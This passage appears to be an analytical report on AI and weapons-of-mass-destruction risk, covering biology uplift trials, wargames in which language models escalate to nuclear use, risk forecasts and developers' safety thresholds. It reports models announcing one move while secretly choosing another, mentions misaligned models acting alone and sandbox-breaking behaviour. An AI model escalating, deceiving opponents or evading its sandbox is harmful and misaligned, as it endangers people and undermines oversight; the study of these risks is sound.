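Critics can also object that the participants used AI badly. They had four hours of training, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model identify what had gone wrong. In a piece published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the people who ran the trial explains that such a trial measures a model's ability and the user's skill together. That is the right measure of what beginners can do now, but it will underestimate what they can do after months of learning or with easier tools built on the same model.

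The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, and they did not have to set it up, obtain the materials or combine the tasks into one project. But a real attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, and with other people. The models also ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to detect dangerous requests, so the result doesn't show how much help the public versions would have given.

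The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members might welcome a reassuring result, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the trial's advisory board and advised on the design, but Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over it. Advance registration and blind judging also made it hard for anyone to steer the outcome.

A more basic objection is that beginners are the wrong people to test. Someone with a biology degree might be much closer to a dangerous ability and could recognise a wrong answer. The METR post acknowledges that the trial addressed only one kind of threat, and it calls for trials of whether AI helps expert teams with new CBRN designs. Those will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define. In 2026 Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on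 written plans for a catastrophic scenario when they used its model Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet. The judges considered none of the plans fully workable. The results suggest that AI does help experts, but Anthropic was testing its own product and nobody had to carry out the plans.

Beginners also do much better with AI on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, participants with little or no experience of complex biology answered hard questions and solved programming problems, in some cases for up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Beginners with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four question sets that both groups answered.

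Only ten people did all the written tasks in the study, they knew whether they were supposed to benefit from AI, and a few found some of the questions online. Despite these weaknesses, the results differ greatly from those of the laboratory trial, and both studies used models from about the same time. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions about laboratory work, experts scored 22 percent on the parts they took and beginners with AI scored 28 percent, while recent models working alone scored between 55 and 61 percent, according to the Hindustan Times article. The beginners missed help that the models could have given them, and would often have done better by copying the AI's answer.

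The most reasonable reading of the evidence on biological weapons is that AI already helps a great deal with the knowledge, that its effect on physical work is positive but uncertain, and that the results from 2025 are a poor guide to what newer models can do. The computer-based results alone would suggest that AI has removed most of the barrier to these weapons, while the laboratory trial alone might suggest that it has removed hardly any.

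### Crisis games with language models

In an early study of AI and nuclear decisions, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run invented countries in a wargame. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use. Companies have replaced those models several times since, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

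Payne's 2026 games were longer and more elaborate. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an action and then privately chose one, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and followed the "escalation ladder" of the strategist Herman Kahn. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally, a random accident replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

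The table gives the share of each model's games in which it went at least that far. Tactical weapons are meant for the battlefield, and strategic ones for targets such as the enemy's cities and missile bases.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
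| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are imprecise because each model made only 14 appearances, 12 against its rivals and two by playing both sides of a game against itself. A single case is therefore 7 percent. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but accidents twice turned its already extreme moves into all-out war. Payne also found nuclear signalling by both sides in 95 percent of the games. This figure is not the rate of nuclear use, since signalling covers alerts, posturing and demonstrations.

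In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and strikes. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of its appearances in games without a deadline and in all of its appearances in games with one. Payne notes, however, that the deadline games also had different stories, so something other than the deadline may have contributed.

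The games may have encouraged escalation. The models played leaders with assigned personalities, one of them risk-tolerant and unpredictable, and some scenarios included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. A model that goes to war under such instructions may just be playing its part well, or may treat the game as fiction, since no one dies. But the rules didn't determine everything, since the models behaved differently under the same rules, and GPT-5.2 mostly avoided nuclear weapons when it had no deadline.

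The lack of human players is a harder objection to answer. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards. No leader has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, but none has faced this particular game, and people might also use nuclear weapons often if they had to win by turn 15. Payne accepts that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. The closest comparison is a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That simulation did not include nuclear options.

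### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues avoided some of these problems by not using a game. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate in a crisis. The researchers asked eight models to recommend an action from a fixed list. For the crisis scenarios, the options were no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and, in some versions, added sentences that raised the pressure. They asked every question five times with the options in random order and collected about 380,000 answers.

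Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers about escalation and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. The answers were also too inconsistent to make the models reliable advisers. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

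The country a model advised affected its recommendations more than the added pressure did. Averaged over the models, the share of nuclear threats and use was 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and about 10 percent when it advised the United States. The sentences that added pressure raised the share by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues don't call the difference between countries a bias, because states have different nuclear policies and a good adviser might take them into account. Language may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found, in Jensen and colleagues' summary, that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

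Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what diplomats do, such as consulting allies or making a conditional offer. Jensen and colleagues say that fixed options let them change one thing at a time, and that military planners also give leaders a list of options to compare. To check how much the format mattered, they added "None of the above" to a sample of questions. Models chose it in 19 percent of the escalation answers, but mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. The study also has no human comparison, so it can show that models differ from one another but not whether any is more dangerous than a person.

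GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and the results look contradictory: it recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers but used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games. Part of the gap comes from counting. A game lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 percent chance of nuclear use on every turn would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 28 percent of games:

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28

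The chance would have to be about 6 percent a turn to reach 64 percent. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the situation, since in a long game the opponent escalates, and the player loses territory and may run out of time. Accidents may also have pushed some moves over the nuclear threshold. A single question about a crisis is therefore likely to understate how readily a model escalates after many rounds of provocation, while a game with a winner may overstate how readily it would advise a government to escalate.

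### Why the results have no common scale

Models used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games, while AI barely helped the beginners in the laboratory. These results do not show that the nuclear danger from AI is larger, because the two kinds of test measure different things.

| | Laboratory trial | Crisis games and questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour the researchers measure | People's | Language models' |
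| What they compare | People with AI and people without it | Mostly one model with another |
| What the main number counts | People who complete a set of tasks | Games or answers that include a nuclear threat or nuclear use |
| What would still have to happen before anyone died | Someone with a motive obtains the materials, makes a real weapon and delivers it | A government relies on such a model, and its leaders follow the advice |

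The trial estimates how much AI changes a person's ability. The games had no comparison group without AI, so they can't show whether AI makes nuclear use more or less likely than it would be with human advisers alone. An analyst also can't infer a person's ability from a model's choices, because the trial tested whether beginners could complete a task and the games tested what models chose to do. A beginner who fails in the laboratory may still want to cause harm, and a model that recommends a strike can't launch one without access to the weapons.

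A better nuclear experiment would resemble the biology trial. Researchers could give officers or former officials the same crisis, let half of them consult an AI system, and count how often each group chose to escalate. Jensen and colleagues recommend studying how people and models decide together. Tests in both fields would then measure AI's effect on people, although a 10 percent rise in nuclear threats and a 10 percent rise in laboratory success would not be equally dangerous.

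Until then, the results apply to different parts of a scenario model. The biology trials are relevant to the pairwise check between AI capability and an attack that depends on AI's help. They don't justify ruling that pair out for 2025-level AI, because the laboratory trial could have missed a substantial effect. They also don't show that AI's help would be essential, since five people finished the core tasks without it. Ritchey's middle mark still fits that pair best. The crisis games are relevant to the pair linking armed forces' reliance on language models with nuclear escalation. They give a reason to examine that pair, but they can't exclude either state, because governments could rely heavily on such models and still reject their advice.

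## How likelihoods are estimated when the categories overlap

Laboratory trials and crisis games measure different things, but a forecaster can express the danger from any weapon as a probability. An analyst can compare two probabilities only if they cover the same period and amount of harm, and can add them only if no event falls into both categories. Published forecasts about AI and these weapons rarely meet both conditions.

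### Forecasts that keep the categories apart

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked separately about nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI in its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The participants were 80 specialists in the risks and 89 "superforecasters" (*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*), who have a record of accurate short-term predictions (the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 2023). They estimated the chance that each cause would kill more than 10 percent of humanity, about 800 million people today, within five years. The table gives the median answers.

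| Cause of the catastrophe | Superforecasters, by 2030 | Superforecasters, by 2050 | Superforecasters, by 2100 | Specialists, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% | 8% |
| AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 12% |
| Engineered pathogens | No figure | No figure | 0.8% | 3% |
| Any cause | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 20% |

The nuclear figure is the chance that nuclear weapons cause enough deaths to meet the threshold. A single strike on a city would fall far short of it, and so would most regional wars. The threshold also affects which category ranks highest. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI one, but for human extinction by 2100, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, they gave AI 0.38 percent and nuclear weapons 0.074 percent.

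The pathogen figures are based on less discussion than the others. The organisers worried that debating engineered pathogens could spread dangerous ideas, so they left the pathogen questions out of the main tournament and asked them in a separate survey at its beginning and end.

On the other questions, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

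Later events give some reason to distrust the low AI figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on 38 questions that had since resolved, both groups had underestimated AI progress. Language models reached scores on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading that specialists had given a probability of 21 to 44 percent and superforecasters 7 to 20 percent. But forecasters who underestimated test scores could still be right that AI won't kill 800 million people, and these errors reveal little about the nuclear forecasts.

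The institute has since studied nuclear and biological risks in more detail. In 2024 it published a survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 experienced forecasters about the chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert put it at 5 percent and the median forecaster at 1 percent. In 2025 it published a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, and at 1.5 percent a year if language models could match a team of leading virologists on a troubleshooting test.

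The 5 percent nuclear estimate can't be compared directly with the 0.3 percent biological estimate, because the biological one is annual. If it stayed at 0.3 percent for 20 years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 5.8 percent, and at 1.5 percent a year it would be about 26 percent. The biological threshold is also a hundred times lower, so even the 20-year figures don't show which weapon is likely to kill more people.

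The biology survey is especially useful for a scenario model because its question was conditional. It gives one probability if AI has a certain ability and another if it doesn't, so an analyst can connect the weapon to the AI capability dimension. The tournament's figure for engineered pathogens averages over all the ways AI might develop, so it can't be assigned to any one of them.

### Adding forecasts that overlap

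A nuclear war that starts with an AI system's false alarm fits both the nuclear question and the AI question, because nuclear weapons kill the victims and the AI system's error causes the war. Similarly, a pandemic that begins when an AI system designs and releases a pathogen fits both the biological question and the AI question.

Forecasters could avoid the overlap by classifying each event only by the immediate cause of death. The AI question would then cover almost no events, since an AI system that killed hundreds of millions of people would probably use a disease, a weapon or a famine. If they instead count every event that would not have happened without AI, the AI question makes sense but shares some events with the others. The medians don't show how individual participants classified these cases, so it is safer to assume that the categories overlap.

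An analyst can put limits on the combined risk even without knowing how much the categories overlap. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at least the chance of the most likely event and at most the sum of all their chances. By the superforecasters' figures for 2100, the chance of a catastrophe from nuclear weapons, AI or engineered pathogens is between 4 percent and 6.93 percent. It would be 4 percent if every AI or pathogen catastrophe were also a nuclear one, and 6.93 percent if no catastrophe had more than one of these causes.

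The specialists' three figures add up to 23 percent, which is more than the 20 percent they gave for all causes together. The excess could be a sign of double counting, but the AI figure comes from specialists in AI and the nuclear figure from specialists in nuclear weapons, so it may only mean that people worry most about what they study.

The medians for each cause also don't have to add up to the median total, even if every forecaster is consistent. If one forecaster sees a 3 percent chance of catastrophe from nuclear weapons alone, another from AI alone and a third from a pathogen alone, the median for each cause is zero, but the median total is 3 percent. To find out how much the categories overlap, the organisers would have to ask each forecaster directly how much of the nuclear risk involves AI.

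### What the 21 percent in the Delphi survey measures

A survey can avoid overlap between weapons by asking about them all in one question. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries, and 214 people completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

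The study covered 24 risks. One of them, "weapons & cyberattacks", combines cyber weapons, lethal autonomous weapons, all CBRN weapons and powerful explosives. For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. On average, they put 21.0 points on "catastrophic" for weapons and cyberattacks, assuming governments and companies took no additional measures against AI risks.

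The experts' 21 percent figure is not an estimate of the chance of an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. Harm counts as catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy or privacy. Cyberattacks could reach the financial threshold without killing anyone. One expert argued that they already do, using a threshold of $20 billion a year, which is presumably $100 billion spread over five years.

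The paper's sample of written reasons suggests that people were thinking mostly about cyberattacks. Of the five excerpts for this risk, four are about cyberattacks or cybercrime, and the other mentions biological and chemical tools only in passing. Five excerpts can't establish what the whole panel had in mind. But a panel that gave cyberattacks 20 points and all the other weapons one point would produce the same result as a panel that did the reverse, and the two would recommend very different policies.

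The same difficulty affects the study's estimate of how much countermeasures could help. When experts imagined that governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts, the figure fell from 21 to 12 percent. The drop could mean they expect better computer security, better control of biological tools, or both. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their grouping may hide important distinctions, but they kept it because experts already had to rate 24 risks in two scenarios and then judge who was vulnerable and who was responsible.

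The 21 percent estimate also comes from fewer people than the study's title suggests. Only 84 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and participants rated severity only for the risks they knew about. The 95 percent interval of 15.1 to 27.5 percent describes the uncertainty in the panel's average, not the probable range of the true risk. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, as the paper notes.

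Merging the weapons did not remove the overlap with other risks. "Dangerous capabilities", which scored 21.5 percent, covers mass harm from AI systems' capabilities, whether through misuse, an AI system pursuing the wrong goals or an accident. Saeri and colleagues write that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Like Chin's CBRN category, "weapons and cyberattacks" includes nuclear weapons but leaves out a nuclear exchange after a false alarm, because it covers only cases where a person deliberately uses AI as a weapon.

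Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference, because they did not ask experts how likely the catastrophes were to occur together and they expect them to be correlated. If the risks overlapped completely, the combined chance could be as low as 21.5 percent, the highest estimate for any single risk.

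The paper cites earlier forecasts of between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for a catastrophe by 2030, which match the tournament's two AI figures for that year. Much of the gap between the tournament and Delphi estimates comes from how they define a catastrophe. The tournament required about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi threshold was one million deaths or a large enough financial loss. Neither result refutes the other or gives the probability that someone will use a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

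### Pricing written scenarios

Another weakness of both forecasts and surveys is that people can't assign a probability to an event they haven't thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose addressing this by combining scenario writing with insurance underwriting. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, then estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The organisers combine these estimates with the record of real events, publish the result and commission another story.

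American insurers already do part of this. Under the federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, the government sends them a detailed description of a fictional attack, in one case a dirty bomb in a large city, and asks what they would have to pay. It does not ask how likely the attack is, so Carpenter and colleagues would add that question and repeat the exercise many times.

Writers and underwriters are kept separate so that a vivid story doesn't seem probable just because it is vivid. A writer has an incentive to make a catastrophe gripping, but an underwriter can still judge that it would almost never happen. The separation works only if the underwriters know enough to be sceptical. Carpenter and colleagues admit that an anxious group could exaggerate both the frequency and the damage, and that a regulator might then ban a technology for no good reason.

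Their mathematical model starts with a standard formula from insurance. The total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes happen on average λ times a year and the average loss is ξ, the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. An analyst who never speculates notices only a share π of the events that the writers could have imagined, and so underestimates the expected loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. For example, suppose the imaginable events happen once in a hundred years on average and cost $100 billion each. An analyst who notices a quarter of them would miss $750 million of expected loss a year.

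Carpenter and colleagues give each category of catastrophe its own frequency and loss distribution (the range of possible losses and how likely each is). They list biological risks and military escalation as separate categories, and include loss of control over nuclear arsenals under escalation. The invented figures below show why this matters.

| Category | Events a year | Loss per event | Expected loss a year |
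|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack | 0.1 | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Nuclear attack | 0.0001 | $1,000 billion | $100 million |
| Both in one category | 0.1001 | About $2 billion | $200 million |

The merged row has the right expected loss, but its average loss of $2 billion per attack matches neither kind of attack. A government that prepared for that amount would have twice what it needed after a chemical attack and a tiny fraction of what it needed after a nuclear one. The two categories have the same expected loss, but the variance, which measures how far losses spread around their average, is a thousand times larger for the nuclear category.

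Separate categories help only if each scenario is in the right one. The paper's example of a "bioweapon" catastrophe involves a nerve agent, which is a chemical weapon. An underwriter using this example would estimate the risk of an attack that can't spread from person to person. Applied to biological weapons, that estimate would understate how dangerous a contagious disease could be.

The stories must also not overlap, either within a category or between categories, because the method adds up their losses. Carpenter and colleagues note this requirement, but it is hard to satisfy with stories. If one writer describes a biological attack that leads to a nuclear strike and another describes a nuclear strike that follows a biological attack, the organisers could count the same event twice, once as biological and once as nuclear. A story set on a particular morning in a particular city will almost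 certainly not happen exactly as written, so the underwriters have to price a wider group of similar events. Carpenter and colleagues do not specify which details the underwriters need for this.

So far the method is only a proposal. Underwriters may never find out whether they priced an imagined catastrophe correctly, as they eventually do with hurricanes. The model assumes that their errors average out to zero, which would not be true if they all shared a blind spot. Publishing the stories could also give attackers ideas. The tournament's organisers kept pathogens out of the main discussion because of the same worry.

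For overlapping weapons, the model's most important simplification is that catastrophes occur independently. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that real catastrophes can cluster and spread from one area to another, and say that a modified model could allow for this. Their stories can already include such links because a story describes a sequence of events. A writer could describe a biological attack that leads to a mistaken accusation and then a nuclear strike, and ask the underwriters to price the whole chain.

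### How the use of one weapon could lead to another

The clearest way a chemical or biological attack could lead to nuclear use is deliberate retaliation. India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, but its 2003 doctrine keeps the option of nuclear retaliation for a major attack with biological or chemical weapons. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy allows nuclear use in response to an attack on Russia or its allies with any weapon of mass destruction. The United States said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that its nuclear weapons also deter non-nuclear attacks with strategic consequences. China, by contrast, says it will not use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances.

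Such statements are weak evidence of what a government would do. Their purpose is to discourage attacks, so a government has reason to sound more willing to retaliate than it is. They also assume an attacker that has territory to strike. In the biological attack that people most often associate with AI, a small group acts with an AI system's help, and a nuclear strike would make little sense against a group hiding in a city. The attack could still lead to nuclear war if the victim wrongly blamed a rival state, or believed the rival had sponsored the group.

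Some routes don't involve retaliation. A disease that disabled the crews of early-warning stations could lead a nuclear-armed state to put its forces on higher alert for fear of missing an attack. A state losing a nuclear war might use chemical or biological weapons it had kept in reserve, since it would have little left to lose by breaking another prohibition.

One kind of weapon can also make the use of another less likely. Before the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein that the United States would respond very strongly if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. Iraq had both but did not use them against the coalition. Historians disagree about whether Saddam feared a nuclear strike, the loss of his regime or something else. If the nuclear threat restrained him, the American nuclear arsenal reduced the chance of a biological attack.

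### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a biological attack over some period is 4 percent, and the chance of nuclear use is 3 percent if no biological attack happens. If the two are independent, the chance of nuclear use after a biological attack is also 3 percent. If a biological attack makes nuclear use more likely, that chance might instead be 20 percent. Real figures can't be derived from the doctrines above.

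| Outcome | Independent | A biological attack raises the nuclear chance to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither weapon | 93.12% | 93.12% |
| Biological only | 3.88% | 3.20% |
| Nuclear only | 2.88% | 2.88% |
| Both | 0.12% | 0.80% |
| At least one weapon | 6.88% | 6.88% |

The chance of both is the chance of a biological attack multiplied by the chance of nuclear use after one:

- Independent: 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.0012
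- With the knock-on effect: 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.008

The chance of both a biological attack and a nuclear strike becomes more than six times as high, but the chance that someone uses at least one weapon stays at 6.88 percent. The additional nuclear strikes all happen in futures that already include a biological attack, so they don't change whether any weapon is used. An analyst who merges the weapons into one dimension would therefore see no difference between the two cases.

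The difference could matter a great deal for policy. Suppose a biological attack kills one million people on average and nuclear use kills 50 million. Without the knock-on effect, the expected number of deaths is 1.54 million. With it, the total chance of nuclear use rises from 3 to 3.68 percent, and expected deaths rise to 1.88 million. Preventing the biological attack would avert 380,000 expected deaths, 340,000 of them from nuclear strikes, so an analyst who counted only deaths from the disease would miss almost nine tenths of the benefit.

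Separate forecasts for each weapon don't show how much the categories overlap. Forecasters asked about each weapon in turn would correctly answer 4 percent for biological attacks and 3.68 percent for nuclear use, since the nuclear figure includes strikes that follow a biological attack. An analyst who then treated the two as independent would put the chance of both at about 0.15 percent instead of 0.8 percent, and the chance of at least one at about 7.5 percent instead of 6.88 percent. To avoid this error, the forecasters would also have to estimate how likely nuclear use is if a biological attack happens.

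Even that answer doesn't show that one event causes the other. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a war between great powers, and that biological attacks happen only in such wars, in 40 percent of them. Nuclear use happens in 20 percent of the wars, whether or not anyone has used a biological weapon, and in about 1.9 percent of futures without a war. These assumptions produce the same percentages as the right-hand column of the table, but the war accounts for the link, and preventing the biological attack would not make nuclear use any less likely. To tell the two explanations apart, an analyst has to ask forecasters what would happen if someone stopped the biological attack and everything else stayed the same.

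## How developers, laws and governments group the categories

Developers, legislators and emergency planners group the weapons differently, mainly because they use the groups for different purposes. Grouping them badly gives a forecaster a misleading estimate. It may also lead an AI company to release a model without testing it for a particular danger, or an emergency planner to stock the wrong medicines.

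### OpenAI's two groupings

OpenAI tests its models against thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023 tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), split the CBRN group. It kept biological and chemical capabilities as a tracked category with thresholds and made nuclear and radiological capabilities a "research category", which OpenAI studies but has not set thresholds for.

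OpenAI says it doesn't track nuclear weapons development because it can't study it fully outside a classified setting. Much of the necessary knowledge is secret, and a builder would also need nuclear material and specialised equipment. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Nuclear weapons easily meet the standard for severity, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but they seem to fall short mainly because the risk is hard to measure. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about building them.

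OpenAI's tracked category includes chemical weapons, but OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm, and it uses the results as the indicator for both. A model that had improved a lot in chemistry but little in biology could therefore stay below a threshold. A model reaches the lower threshold, "High", if it gives a novice meaningful help with a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the upper threshold, "Critical", if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the work on a biological threat without people. The examples at this level are all biological.

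OpenAI considers two ways a dangerous capability could lead to harm. A malicious user could exploit the model, or a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could act on its own. OpenAI uses the same capability category in both cases and changes only the safeguards. Most of the scenario studies described earlier instead put a biological attack in a different class if an AI system carried it out.

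The second version still seems to be in force. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising it, but the company did not seem to have replaced it by early November, when it rated another model under its framework.

For regulators, however, OpenAI groups the four types of weapon together, although it uses a different grouping for its tests. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, lists CBRN as one risk alongside cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its safety work and the newer document as an application of it.

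### Anthropic's move from CBRN to CB

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, also began with the wider group. The May 2025 version set thresholds for Anthropic's models on CBRN weapons as a whole. After a complete rewrite in February 2026, the policy named only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) lists the changes in each version but gives no reason for leaving out nuclear and radiological weapons. The lack of a threshold doesn't mean that Anthropic has no nuclear safeguards, since it had worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a program that detects dangerous nuclear conversations.

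The two remaining thresholds are CB-1 and CB-2. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and a model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to be broader. As of April 2026, it covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as expert teams with moderate resources, cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. That month, Anthropic admitted that, read literally, "many models already" gave significant help with novel weapons, as quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). It said this reading did not match the risk it had in mind and that it would probably change the wording, which it did in May. According to ConductAtlas'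 *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model must now be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, and Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

A critic could fairly say that Anthropic moved the threshold just as its models were reaching it. The new wording is more precise about what the company fears, but the threshold also seems harder to meet. An analyst who uses "CB-2" as a state in a scenario model should therefore note which version of the policy the definition comes from.

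### What the latest system cards report

Anthropic publishes its test results in a system card for each major model. In September 2026 it judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported the same result. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and they limited its ability to replace scarce experts.

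The most recent card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards, and Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on two research problems, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very useful for literature review and computation but overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

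Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. These are their own impressions, unlike the laboratory trial's comparison with people who had no AI. The feasibility scores are better evidence for the decision, and thezvi agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have changed it. Anterola and colleagues make a similar complaint about the policy itself, which no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed a threshold.

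The classification affects people who have no interest in weapons. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the widely available Fable blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos instead. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 percent fewer biology requests than its predecessor. If Anthropic broadened the category, similar safeguards would presumably hinder more chemists or nuclear engineers.

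### Google DeepMind, Meta and a common standard

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps all four kinds of weapon in one category and divides it by the amount of harm. A model reaches the critical level if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Version 3.1, from April 2026, added a lower level for attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe. A chemical attack in one city might fall under the lower level and a contagious disease under the higher one, although the framework doesn't attach numbers to "significant" or "severe".

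Developers that use a single category can still analyse specific scenarios within it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes how the company uses case studies and expert judgement to identify separate CBRN scenarios, estimates the harm in each and decides which to prioritise. It calls the estimates "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 covers chemical and biological weapons but has no nuclear or radiological category. It starts from outcomes that Meta wants to prevent and works back to what a model would have to contribute to them. Chemical weapons appear only in the outcome that involves less skilled attackers.

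| Developer | Weapons in the category | Threshold for helping less skilled attackers | Threshold for helping experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical | A novice makes a known threat | An expert develops a highly dangerous new threat |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological | CB-1: a known weapon | CB-2: a novel weapon |
| Google DeepMind | All four CBRN weapons | Two levels, for significant and severe harm | None |
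| Meta, 2025 | Chemical and biological | A known weapon with medium impact | A biological weapon with high impact |

Other companies use different labels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists one developer whose label refers only to help with biological weapons and another that groups CBRN and cyber weapons under malicious use.

Anterola and colleagues looked for a common minimum that outsiders could check. The lower thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are similar in wording, since all three concern attackers without great expertise or resources. But the companies test for them differently, so two companies could make the same promise but act on different test results. The upper thresholds had too little in common to derive such a minimum.

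To replace the wording with something measurable, the paper uses expected harm:

Risk = N × P × H

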